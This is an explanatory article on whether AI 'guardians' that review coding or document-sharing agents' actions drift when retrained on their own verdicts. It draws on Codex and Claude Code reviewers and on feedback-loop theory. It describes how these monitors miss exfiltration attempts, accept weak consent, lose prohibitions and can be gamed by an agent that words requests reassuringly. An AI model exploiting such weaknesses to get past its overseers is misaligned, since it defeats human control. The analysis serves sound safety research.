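# Can a guardian AI that learns from its own approvals and rejections drift from its original safety constraints?

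## What is a learning guardian, and what would count as drift?

A guardian is an AI system that approves or rejects the actions another AI system proposes. Firms have begun to use guardians because AI agents (programs built on language models that run commands, send messages and move files without a person at each step) propose far more actions than people can check. Most guardians apply rules that people wrote and only people revise. A learning guardian also learns from its own approvals and rejections, so its past decisions help set the standard for later ones. Over time, many small changes to that standard could move the guardian away from the rules it started with.

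In an imaginary firm, an AI assistant handles requests to send documents to outsiders. An accountant asks for last year's invoices, and the assistant proposes to email a spreadsheet. Before the email is sent, the guardian receives the proposed action (the file and the address) and any context its designers chose to supply, such as the accountant's request, the firm's rule and the register of clients' consents. It returns a verdict, usually with a reason. If the guardian approves, the email is sent. If it rejects the proposal, the assistant can ask a person or propose something safer, perhaps the same spreadsheet without the names. Either way, the software adds an entry to the decision log, the stored record of proposed actions, verdicts and any later corrections. A fixed guardian's log is used only for audits, but a learning guardian's log is also material for updates, meaning any changes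 to the guardian's weights, memory, thresholds or written policy.

The firm's rule is that no client's personal data leaves without recorded consent. The original constraint is this rule as the firm gave it to the guardian at deployment and intended it to be understood. The guardian applies a learned approximation of the constraint, and the two can differ even on the first day. A false approval occurs when the guardian approves an action that breaks the original constraint, and a false refusal occurs when it rejects an action that the constraint allows.

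### From the Etzionis' proposal to commercial products

The idea of a guardian AI predates today's agents. In 2016, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren called for "AI guardians" in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*. Oren was a computer science professor at the University of Washington and head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (UW CSE, 2016). The first reason they gave was that the systems in need of oversight learn. Such a system keeps collecting data after its launch and may "stray considerably from the guidelines" its programmers gave it, and no human can follow the changes in real time. For example, a self-driving car might learn to speed from the older cars around it. A type of guardian they called a monitor would travel with the car to prevent this.

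The Etzionis wrote much less about guardians that learn. They did suggest that researchers train machine-learning systems on collections of legal and ethical dilemmas labeled with the desired outcomes, and one of their types, the "ethics bot", infers its owner's moral preferences from the owner's past behavior. In neither case does the guardian learn from its own verdicts. On the question of who guards the guardians, they said people should keep the final say and an off switch. They compared a guardian to a household circuit breaker, which is far less sophisticated than the electrical system around it but quite reliable. The comparison does not fit a guardian that learns from its own verdicts, because a circuit breaker does not change its limit based on the currents it has let through.

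The research firm Gartner has since turned "guardian agents" into a product category. Gartner (2025) divided them into reviewers, which check AI-generated output; monitors, which track actions for later follow-up; and protectors, which adjust or block actions while the system runs. Only protectors are guardians in the strict sense. Gartner also predicted that guardian agents would take 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* describes three phases of development, starting with quality control, followed by observation and then protection. None of them includes learning from past decisions. A first market guide followed. According to The Hacker News (2026), its mandatory features include traceability of each agent's actions and continuous evaluation.

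The best-documented guardians in use review the actions of coding agents. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, operates inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and what it can reach on the network. Codex must ask for approval to act outside the sandbox, and under a setting described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second Codex agent answers instead of the user. This reviewer receives a compact transcript of the session and the exact request, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can make read-only checks before returning a verdict with a rationale. After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer route or stop and ask. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the turn. Codex keeps the transcripts of these reviews by default, so a decision log exists. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz,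 Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 went to review, where the guardian approved 713 and denied seven.

Anthropic's counterpart is auto mode in its coding agent, Claude Code. Read-only actions and most edits inside the project run without review. Nearly every other action not covered by an explicit rule goes to a second model, the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fixed prompt, the same for every customer, with three slots where customers specify what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's prose, so that the agent's arguments cannot lead it to a bad decision. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, recent versions of Claude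 Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default on every plan.

### Do these products learn from their verdicts?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a reviewer that learns from its own approvals and rejections. The Codex reviewer applies a written policy that OpenAI publishes and that companies and users can edit. A user who overrides a denial gets one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again and may still deny. The override does not extend to similar actions. In Claude Code, an approval typed into the conversation covers a single action unless the user words it as a standing approval. Anthropic says that prohibitions typed there are "not stored as rules", and that the classifier re-reads them from the transcript at every check.

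The documentation doesn't mention either company's reviewer learning from its own verdicts, but that doesn't prove that neither does. Both companies also update their reviewers themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company strengthened its classifier after outside testers attacked it, and mentions that OpenAI had just released a new version of Auto-review. On the published evidence, though, past verdicts affect future standards only through people's decisions.

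Codex and Claude Code both offer ways for past activity to influence later permissions. OpenAI suggests that users have Codex analyse past review traffic before they change the policy. Claude Code has a command, /auto-mode-setup, that drafts new entries for the classifier's list of trusted infrastructure. According to Anthropic's configuration reference, it draws partly on the hosts, storage buckets and command names found in commands that Claude ran in recent sessions. Those commands had already been allowed, so earlier permissions help shape the draft of later ones. The user accepts or discards the draft as a whole and can adjust single entries only afterwards. This is the closest either product comes to a guardian that learns from its own approvals, but it differs from one because the user must accept the draft.

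Past approvals can also sway a verdict within one session, without any update. When Anthropic's engineers examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through, they found that in most cases it had identified the danger correctly but then accepted weak evidence of the user's consent, such as an earlier approval of a similar action. A prohibition, by contrast, can be lost. A user's instruction not to push code is recorded only in the transcript, so it can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. The verdict may then change even though the user has not withdrawn the instruction.

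Guardians that learn from deployment exist mostly in research. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes existing guardrails, the filters and checks that developers put around language models, as largely fixed during use. It adds a memory of user-reported mistakes to a guard model whose weights stay fixed.

### What an update changes, and where its labels come from

An update can change a guardian in four places. The weights are the model's numerical parameters, which retraining adjusts. Memory is a store of past cases or lessons that the guardian consults when a new request arrives, and updating it leaves the model itself unchanged. A threshold is the estimated risk above which the guardian refuses. Written policy is text that the guardian takes as instructions, such as the three slots in Claude Code or the policy file in Codex.

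A guardian's verdicts can change substantially even when it has learned nothing about the cases. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second reviews whatever the first flagged, using the same prompt but with an instruction to reason carefully. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the benign actions in a sample of real traffic, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, adding the second stage also raised the share of synthetic attempts to smuggle data out that got through, from 1.8% to 5.7%. Anthropic changed the strictness through instructions and extra reasoning, but adjusting a numerical threshold makes the same kind of trade between false refusals and false approvals.

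To learn from a case, a guardian also needs a label, an answer to treat as correct. The easiest to obtain is a self-generated label, which is the guardian's own earlier decision. If it approved the spreadsheet last month and nobody has reviewed that decision since, the training data can record "approve" as the correct answer.

A human label is one that a person reached by examining the case. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they get. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command during a coding session, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the automatic alternative. Even so, it is hard to treat a click on "approve" as a considered judgement,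 so a log of such clicks does not amount to a set of human labels.

The remaining source is an observed outcome, such as a client complaining about a leak or an auditor finding a file where it should not be. Such an outcome does not depend on how carefully anyone read the request, but it may come months later, and many leaks are never discovered.

### The document-sharing firm in numbers

Suppose the firm's guardian reviews 10,000 requests a month, 200 of which would break the constraint. At the start, it approves 20 of those 200 and refuses 98 of the 9,800 legitimate requests.

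| | Breaks the constraint | Allowed by the constraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian approves | 20 (false approvals) | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Guardian rejects | 180 | 98 (false refusals) | 278 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The false approval rate is therefore 20/200, or 10%, and the false refusal rate is 98/9,800, or 1%. These figures are invented but plausible. Trębacz and colleagues reported that OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped the user's wishes, and turned down 0.9% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. In Anthropic's first published figures, its classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of benign ones.

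Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well such a guardian protects people. It is right 98.8% of the time, but a guardian that approved everything would be right 98% of the time and protect nobody. Wrong rejections are also easier to notice than wrong approvals. More than a third of the rejections (98 of 278) are mistakes, and each one leaves an employee waiting for a document to go out. Only about one in 486 approvals is a mistake, and the employee who made the request has no reason to complain.

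### What counts as drift

Drift is a change in the guardian's verdicts on cases where the original constraint and the right answer under it have not changed. In machine learning, the word often refers instead to a change in the incoming data.

Not every new verdict is drift. When a client signs a consent form, the right answer about her file changes, and a guardian that begins to approve its release has adapted as it should. Correcting errors is also wanted, although the definition of drift covers it. If an update leads the guardian to refuse five of the 20 requests it used to approve wrongly, its verdicts have changed on cases whose right answers have not. This change is welcome because it moves the guardian towards the constraint. Movement away from the constraint is dangerous, and one update can cause movement in both directions. Suppose that retraining halves the firm's false refusals,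 from 98 to 49, but raises its false approvals from 20 to 30. Total errors fall from 118 to 79 and the staff are happier, but ten more requests a month are approved in breach of the constraint.

A similar mixture appeared when Anthropic hardened its classifier against attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the revised classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. People made this update on purpose, and it was plainly an improvement on balance, but on that 2% it was also drift in the bad direction.

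A deliberate rule change differs from drift because it changes which answers are right. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the health company Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve actions that communicate with other people, such as sending emails. The classifier now blocks messages it might have let through before, because someone responsible for the matter decided it should. The imaginary firm might likewise decide that auditors under contract may receive client files without consent. A guardian that follows that decision has not drifted, even if the decision seems unwise.

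Drift is harder to distinguish from deliberate change when a rule loosens through many small exceptions. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for some kind of shell command, and many of these permissions were so broad that they effectively allowed any command. (Auto mode suspends the broadest ones while it is on.) It is doubtful that anyone who added such exceptions one at a time chose their combined effect. A change specification, a written statement of what an update may alter, what it may not, and who must agree, can help separate deliberate changes from the accumulated effect of small exceptions.

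The number of false approvals can also change because the requests have changed, even if the guardian has not. If the firm takes on a payroll business and the number of requests that break the constraint rises from 200 to 400 a month, a guardian with unchanged error rates will make 40 false approvals instead of 20, though it would judge last month's requests as it did before. The reverse case is more misleading. If the number of such requests falls to 100 and the guardian approves 20 of them, the monthly count stays the same while the error rate doubles. Even the doubled rate does not prove that the guardian has changed, since the 100 requests may be harder to judge than the earlier 200.

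To find out whether the guardian has drifted, someone has to test it on the same cases before and after the update. These cases can come from a reference set, a fixed collection that people have labelled under the original constraint and that is never used for training. The results can then inform an approval policy, the rule for deciding whether a proposed update replaces the current guardian. The decision log cannot replace the reference set because it does not show which approvals were correct. It lists 9,722 approvals and 278 rejections for the first month, but someone would have to check the approvals to learn that 20 of them were wrong.

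## What happens when a guardian is retrained on its own verdicts?

When a firm retrains its guardian on the decision log, the guardian learns partly from its own unreviewed verdicts (self-generated labels). Each approval in the log makes the new guardian more likely to approve similar requests, and an unnoticed mistaken approval carries the same weight in training as a correct one. The new guardian's approvals then enter the log and serve as labels for the next retraining.

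If a guardian only repeated the patterns in its training data, retraining it on its own verdicts would preserve its mistakes without adding to them. The mistakes multiply if its verdicts differ from that data in a consistent direction, because each round then adds labels that lean further that way. Many classifiers do this when they cannot tell cases apart, because they give the most common answer every time.

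### A borderline class, round by round

Suppose a much larger firm has the same consent rule. Some of its clients signed an old contract in which a handwritten clause determines whether the firm may share their files. The guardian does not receive the contracts, so it cannot tell requests about these clients apart. Reviewers who read the contracts approved 700 of 1,000 such requests and refused the other 300. The guardian's best guess for each request is therefore approval, so it approves them all.

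In each later round, another 1,000 of these requests arrive. Reviewers examine 100 and, as before, approve 70 and refuse 30. The guardian decides the other 900 alone and approves every one. The firm adds all 1,000 labels to the record and retrains the guardian.

| Rounds of retraining | Approvals in the record | Refusals in the record | Share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 300 | 70% |
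| 1 | 1,670 | 330 | 83.5% |
| 2 | 2,640 | 360 | 88% |
| 10 | 10,400 | 600 | 94.5% |

Every round adds 970 approvals and 30 refusals to the record, so the share of approvals rises towards 97%. The reviewers still refuse 30% of the requests they examine, but their refusals fall from 30% of the record to just over 3%.

The guardian approved the whole class from the start, so its verdicts stay the same, but they become harder to correct. At first, 401 extra refusals would have made "reject" the more common label. After ten rounds, it would take 9,801. Reviewers who examine 100 requests a round can never catch up, because the guardian adds 900 approvals each round.

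Verdicts also change if the guardian needs more confidence to release some files than others. Suppose the firm lets it release medical records only when it estimates at least a 90% chance that the client's contract allows this. On the original record the estimate is 70%, so the guardian withholds the medical records of clients with the old contract. After three rounds, the share of approvals reaches 90.25% and the guardian begins to release them. This is drift, because neither the constraint nor any contract has changed. About three in ten of the new approvals are likely to be false.

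### An older version of the problem

Signal-detection engineers studied this loop decades ago. Their "decision-directed" receivers used past decisions to estimate what they needed for the next ones. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, compared a machine that learned from a teacher with one that learned from its own output. Only the taught machine converged on the best possible detector, but Scudder found that the other would perform almost as well in any practical case.

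Davisson and Schwartz (1970), in *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors*, found a worse possibility in a receiver that estimated how often each of two signals occurred by counting its own decisions. A run of errors could distort the estimate, which caused more errors, until the estimate converged to 0 or 1. This "runaway", as they called it, was certain when the signal was too weak relative to the noise, but already quite improbable at moderate signal strengths.

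A receiver that avoids a runaway can still settle on a wrong estimate, because it treats all its past decisions as correct. Kazakos (1974), in *Optimal Design of an Unsupervised Adaptive Classifier with Unknown Priors*, designed a correction for the receiver's expected errors. To calculate those errors, the designer must know exactly how the observations vary under each signal, and nobody has comparable knowledge of what future forbidden requests will look like.

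A guardian could enter the same runaway feedback loop if it used its own rejections to estimate how common violations are. Each missed violation would make violations seem rarer, so the guardian would require stronger evidence before rejecting a request and would miss more. A guardian could also become stricter. The one in the document-sharing firm rejects 278 requests a month although only 200 break the constraint, so counting its rejections would lead it to overestimate how common violations are.

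### A limit on how far the bias can grow

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the modern analysis of this loop. In its setting, developers first train a model on human labels. In each later round, they add *m* new human labels and *k* labels produced by the current model, then retrain on everything collected so far. The paper examines how far an average over the model's labels, such as the share of pictures labeled as dogs, can move from the same average in the original human labels.

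The answer depends on a property called consistent calibration. A training method is consistently calibrated, with error δ, if the models it produces differ in expectation from their own training data by at most δ on the chosen average. This must hold for every possible way of labelling the same kind of inputs, including labellings with many mistakes. Because the property concerns only averages, a model can satisfy it and still be wrong about many individual cases.

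Their theorem is that the model's total bias never exceeds ((m + k)/m) × δ, however many rounds pass, provided that δ does not grow as the training set does. The proof follows the record's bias, *b*, from one round to the next. A model trained on the record has a bias of at most *b* + δ. Its *k* labels push the record further from the human average, while the *m* human labels pull it back. The push is at most *k*δ and the pull is *mb*. These balance when *b* is *k*δ/*m*, so the record's bias cannot rise beyond that. A model trained on that record can add one more δ, which gives the total.

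Human labels therefore limit the drift even when they are a minority. If they stop arriving, *m* is zero and the theorem sets no limit. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) builds on a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that covers this case. When language models learn only from their predecessors' output, and do so approximately as Bayesian reasoning prescribes, each generation amplifies the biases that the models had before they saw any data. A guardian trained this way might drift towards biases that neither its reviewers nor its first record contained.

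The old contracts show why δ matters. The guardian approves all of them, but only 70% are approved in the record, so δ is at least 30 percentage points. If people supply a tenth of the labels, the limit is 300 points, which is too high to rule out any amount of drift. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate the same failure with a classifier that can't tell whether the female healthcare workers in pictures are doctors or nurses. If two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse", its best guess is "nurse" for every picture.

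The alternative is a model that behaves like a sampler, labelling a random two-thirds of the pictures "nurse" and the rest "doctor". This keeps the proportions stable but would be a strange way to issue verdicts. For 1,000 requests under the old contracts, a guardian that approved 70% at random would make about 210 false approvals and 210 false refusals. One that approved everything would make 300 false approvals and no false refusals. Sampling prevents some leaks, but it refuses many legitimate requests and makes more mistakes overall.

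### What happened in the experiments

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop in three settings. In the first, a classifier sorted small synthetic pictures into ten categories, and half of the pictures showed dogs. They began with 50,000 labels and added 5,000 a round for 90 rounds. The share of pictures the model labeled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points, respectively, because the training set had grown tenfold.

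The classifier was stable even though it always returned its top answer. Taori and Hashimoto explain this by citing earlier findings about classifiers that fit their training labels almost perfectly. Within a group of similar inputs, such classifiers tend to output labels in the same proportions as the training data, much as a sampler would.

The second setting was far less stable. A model described activities in photographs and labelled the people in them as male or female. For activities where about 70% of the human labels were female, the first model already labelled 90% of people as female, so the estimated δ was 20 points. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied four-fifths of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Labels for activities with a male majority shifted towards male. The two shifts partly cancel out, so an overall count of male and female labels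 could have hidden much of the change.

In the third experiment, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences and supplied 80% of the new text. The researchers counted quotation marks, which were common in repetitive output. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 2.5 to 5.7 when the software searched for the most likely text, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled among likely words. The increase to 5.7 exceeded the researchers' calculated limit. They had estimated δ from the first model alone, and they acknowledge that this estimate can be too low because δ is defined over every possible labelling.

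Toxic language became less common. By the researchers' measure, 23% of the human-written text was toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's. With the search method, the model's figure fell to 11.5%. The feedback had exaggerated an existing departure from the human data, which here was towards less toxicity. A guardian that starts out too strict could likewise become stricter.

All three experiments used models that are now old, and none involved a guardian. Their relevance depends on how a guardian reaches its verdicts. If it returns the more likely of "approve" and "reject", it resembles the search method more than the sampler. But the dog classifier also returned its top answer and stayed stable, so firms would have to measure δ for their own guardians.

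### The limit applied to the document-sharing firm

The document-sharing firm needs to track the share of all requests that its guardian approves in breach of the constraint. In correct human labels, this share is zero. The firm's first guardian makes 20 false approvals in 10,000 requests, or 0.2%. Suppose that training never adds more than δ, which is also 0.2%. If people supply half of the new labels, the limit is 0.4%, or 40 false approvals a month. If they supply a tenth, the limit is 2%, or 200 a month, which means the guardian would approve every request that breaks the constraint.

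These are upper bounds, so they give no reason to expect 200 false approvals. The guardian might stay at 20, or improve as its record grows. The calculation shows only that when people supply a tenth of the labels, the theorem no longer rules out a guardian that approves everything.

The assumed value of δ may also be too low. Suppose the forbidden requests look alike to the guardian, and at some point 60% of them are labeled "approve" in the record. A guardian that picks the more common label would then approve all of them. False approvals would make up 1.2% of its training data and 2% of its verdicts, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. With that δ, even a firm that gets half of its labels from people has a limit of 160 false approvals rather than 40.

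The theorem also assumes that people label cases drawn at random from all requests, and the limit measures false approvals only if those labels are correct. Reviewers who see only rejections will find none of the 20 false approvals, and the log usually lacks the outcomes of rejected actions. Reviewers who defer to the guardian add labels that the log counts as human but that do little to correct its errors. If 5,000 of 10,000 new labels come from reviewers but 4,000 of those merely copy the guardian, the limit that applies is 10δ rather than 2δ.

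It therefore helps to know where a label came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulates a related problem, in which people pass on what an AI system reported without adding evidence of their own. The more confident the model was, the more of these second-hand reports came back to it. Training models to give less weight to such reports reduced drift and related errors by 65 to 77% on average for one family of models, Qwen, and by 79 to 91% for another, Phi. The simulation lasted only three rounds and used formulas to represent people. To apply the idea, a firm would need a decision log that records whether each label is a reviewer's own finding or a repeated verdict.

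### Can a classifier gain from its own labels?

Developers train classifiers on their own labels because this often makes them more accurate. The dog classifier improved even as its bias grew. How much harm this does depends on which mistakes the process leaves uncorrected.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) separates the errors that a verifier (a second model that checks answers) can detect from the errors it accepts, which make up its blind region. Learning to avoid detectable errors can also remove some blind ones, because what the model learns carries over to similar cases. Self-training weakens this effect because it reuses wrongly accepted answers as correct labels. After eight rounds, self-training still left fewer errors than no learning, but the reused mistakes had cancelled part of the gain.

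The balance may not last, because in the paper's equations the benefit shrinks as the detectable errors run out, while the reused mistakes increase the remaining blind errors by a fixed fraction every round. If that fraction is above zero and blind errors remain, they must eventually grow. The model also keeps the verifier fixed, but a guardian that learns from its own approvals is itself the verifier, so its blind region could expand too.

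A label pool can also settle quickly. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) describes a classifier for networks of linked items that starts with labels from a language model and then revises them. The labels usually stopped changing within two to four rounds, and 83 to 98% of the corrections came in the first round. When handling disagreements, the method considers how reliable the language model is in that part of the network. Stable labels are not necessarily correct, as in the example of the old contracts, where the guardian's verdicts are perfectly stable and 30% of them are wrong.

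Developers who let a model write its own labels can add independent checks. *LP Mining with LP2Graph* (2026) describes such a design for a system that sorts research on railway rescheduling. The system accepts a label automatically only if the classifier is confident and the label agrees with written rules. After every round, the classifier is retested on a set of human-labelled cases, and an earlier version can be restored if the results get worse. The confidence check would not help with the old contracts, because the guardian's estimate rises with every round of its own approvals. The human-labelled cases would still show that reviewers refuse three in ten.

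A guardian can still drift when it is retrained on audited labels instead of its own verdicts. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a safety classifier retrained on 480 audited labels. The share of harmful material it caught rose by 6.3 percentage points, but in four of five training runs it blocked so much harmless material that it failed a standard it had previously met.

### When the agent adapts to the guardian

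Taori and Hashimoto assume that the inputs stay the same while the model changes. A guardian's inputs come from an AI agent, which may learn which proposals the guardian approves. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, studied a comparable situation among people. Their main example is a college that retrains its admissions model every year on its own past decisions plus a few human labels. Applicants know last year's model and change their applications to meet its criteria if the effort is worthwhile.

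Xie and Zhang proved that the expected acceptance rate rises in every round. They illustrate the mechanism with a training set of four people, two of whom are qualified. Four new applicants then adapt to the model. Three are now qualified, but the model accepts all four and labels them as qualified. Adding two human labels, one positive and one negative, brings the record to seven positive labels out of ten. The next model is trained on this record and accepts applicants more readily.

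If there are few enough human labels relative to the model's own, the acceptance rate tends to 100%. Xie and Zhang could not derive the exact threshold, but in their experiments the rate approached 100% when the model supplied 2,000 labels a round and people supplied 100.

By contrast, the share of applicants who are truly qualified rises when applicants first respond to the model but can fall afterwards. As the standard loosens, fewer applicants need to improve, and those who do need to improve less. Xie and Zhang proved a steady decline only under certain conditions on how applicants' features and qualifications are distributed, but they found the same pattern in simulations that violated those conditions, including some based on real credit data. The share never falls below its starting level, because Xie and Zhang assume that any change an applicant makes is a real improvement.

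The firm's assistant could respond in the same way. At first it might learn to remove clients' names from spreadsheets because the guardian rejects files that contain them. If the guardian then becomes more lenient, the assistant can stop removing the names and still get approval, so more requests would pass even though fewer of them complied with the original constraints.

An assistant could also learn to describe the same file in more reassuring terms. This would be gaming rather than improvement, and Xie and Zhang's model excludes it. The request would still break the constraint, so each additional approval gained this way would be a false approval.

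Their remedy also uses sampling, but applies it to the training labels instead of the verdicts. When the model estimates a 70% chance that an applicant is qualified, it records the applicant as qualified with a probability of 70%, whatever decision the applicant received. In theory, the record then keeps the standard of the human labels, including any bias in them. For the old contracts, the firm would record about 630 of the guardian's 900 verdicts as approvals and 270 as rejections, so the share of approvals would stay near 70%. The guardian would still be unable to identify which contracts allow sharing, so somebody would have to read them.

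## What can a guardian not learn from the actions it rejected?

A firm could train its guardian on the outcomes of its decisions instead of on unchecked verdicts, but only for approvals. An approved email may later cause a complaint, but nobody can observe whether a rejected email would have done any harm, because it was never sent.

| | Breaks the constraint | Allowed by the constraint |
|---|---|---|
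| Guardian approves | The file goes out. A client may complain or an auditor may find the file, perhaps months later. | The file goes out and no harm follows. |
| Guardian rejects | No file goes out, so no leak can confirm the refusal. | No file goes out, so no harmless delivery can show that the refusal was wrong. |

In the document-sharing firm's first month, the guardian rejected 278 requests, 180 rightly and 98 wrongly. It cannot tell from later events which rejections were wrong. Employees may complain, but they can complain about correct rejections too.

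### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses bail as its example. A judge has to release a defendant for the court to find out whether he will miss a hearing. If an algorithm recommends releasing someone whom the judge jailed, no one can tell from the records whether the advice was good. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, hiring and social media moderation. Of these, moderation is probably the closest to a guardian's work.

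The firm can check its rejections more easily than the court can, because its rule concerns consent, and a person can look up whether a client consented even if the file never left the firm. Rules about consequences are harder to check. If a guardian must block commands that would damage a database, nobody can look up what a blocked command would have done.

Missing outcomes also make a lenient guardian harder to test than a strict one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls comparing an algorithm with the loan officers of a small lender. When the officers had made a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right. But there were no repayment records for loans the officers had refused and the algorithm would have made. A guardian's log similarly lacks outcomes for rejected actions, so it can't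 be used in this way to test the more dangerous kind of update, which approves what the guardian used to reject.

Suppose the firm considers an update that would keep every existing approval and also approve 60 of the 278 rejected requests. The firm cannot tell from the logged outcomes how many of those 60 break the constraint, so the update could add anywhere from zero to 60 false approvals. If the firm considers a false refusal a tenth as bad as a false approval, the update's effect could range from as bad as adding 60 false approvals to as good as preventing six. D'Amour, explaining a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that the same data cannot narrow such a range without further assumptions.

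Decision-makers who differ in leniency can supply some of the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released. The algorithm then rejects more of them until it is as strict as another judge, and the researchers compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with how many of those released by the other judge did. Contraction still can't show what defendants whom even the most lenient judge jailed would have done if released.

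A randomised trial can measure how many more false refusals one guardian makes than another, apart from chance variation, if every false approval is discovered. Suppose each guardian receives 5,000 requests. One rejects 139 and makes ten false approvals, while the other rejects 120 and makes 15. Random assignment gives both about the same number of forbidden requests, *V*. The stricter guardian has correctly refused *V* − 10 requests, so its other 149 − *V* rejections are false refusals. By the same calculation, the lenient guardian makes 135 − *V* false refusals. The stricter one therefore makes 14 more, whatever *V* is. But the firm has to let the lenient guardian handle real requests, which means actually approving five more forbidden ones.

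### The cost of approving doubtful requests

Learning theorists described this kind of feedback long before the term "selective labels" existed. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied a learner that finds out the right answer only for what it accepts. The name comes from a person who must bite an apple to find out whether it is rotten. Biting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the person never finds out about the second kind.

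How much the lack of feedback on rejected actions matters depends on the rule. Suppose only one outside address may receive client files, and the guardian does not know which. If it were told the right answer after every request, it could reject everything until it wrongly rejected the authorised address and learned which one it was. Without that feedback, it could reject the authorised address forever. If instead every address is allowed except one, the guardian can approve everything until the first detected leak identifies the forbidden address.

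*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) uses abstract versions of these two rules. It proves that, if one of the rules under consideration fits every case, a learner's expected number of mistakes in the worst case either stays constant, grows with the square root of the number of cases, or grows in proportion to that number. The square-root rate never occurs when the learner sees every answer. The single authorised address falls in the square-root group, so a hundredfold increase in requests means about ten times as many mistakes.

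The square root arises because trial approvals reduce false refusals but add false approvals. Suppose a learner that sees every answer makes at most *M*₊ false approvals and *M*₋ false refusals over *T* requests. If it sees answers only for requests it approves, it can approve a random fraction *p* of those it would otherwise reject. It then needs about 1/*p* encounters to discover each kind of false refusal, which allows up to *M*₋/*p* false refusals. The trial approvals add at most *pT* false approvals. The sum is smallest when *p* is √(*M*₋/*T*), which gives Helmbold and colleagues' limit of *M*₊ + 2√(*TM*₋) expected mistakes. If *M*₊ and *M*₋ are both ten and there are 10,000 requests, losing the answers to rejected requests raises the limit from 20 mistakes to about 642.

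A guardian cannot treat a leaked file and a delayed one as equally bad, as this calculation does. If the document-sharing firm's guardian approved a random tenth of its 278 rejections as a test, it would send about 28 extra files. About ten would turn out to have been wrongly rejected, but the other 18 would break the constraint, nearly doubling the month's false approvals.

The test could also produce wrong labels. If the firm discovers only one leak in 20, about 17 of those 18 breaches would appear harmless. The firm would see roughly 27 uneventful approvals out of 28 and might conclude that its guardian was far too strict.

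Random approvals also reward persistence. An assistant that resubmitted a forbidden request ten times, with a 10% chance of approval each time, would have a 65% chance of getting it through. Chase and Mehalel showed in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that a learner can do without randomness if a somewhat higher limit on mistakes is acceptable, but it must still accept some cases to learn about them. Choosing which cases to examine first helps with some rules. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) analysed a learner that receives all the cases in advance and picks the order. They proved that the problem of the single authorised address still has roughly a square-root rate. For a guardian, trial approvals make most sense when someone can undo the action, such as an edit to a file with a saved earlier version.

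### Runaway feedback and reweighting

Even when a guardian approves some requests of every kind, it collects more evidence about the kinds it approves most. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed that such uneven evidence can badly mislead a system. In the paper's model, one police officer covers two districts. An urn contains red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day the software draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

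If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of visits to B approaches 100%, because more visits to B uncover more crime there, which leads to more visits. In simulations based on data from Oakland, the model eventually sent all the police to the busier of two districts, although the right share was 56.7%. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

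A guardian could enter a similar loop if it judged how safe a kind of request is by counting approvals that caused no complaint. Suppose accountants and lawyers each ask for 1,000 files, and 99% of the requests in both groups are harmless. If the guardian approves a random 900 of the accountants' requests and 100 of the lawyers', it counts about 891 approvals without complaint for accountants and 99 for lawyers. Accountants then seem nine times as safe, so the guardian approves even more of their requests.

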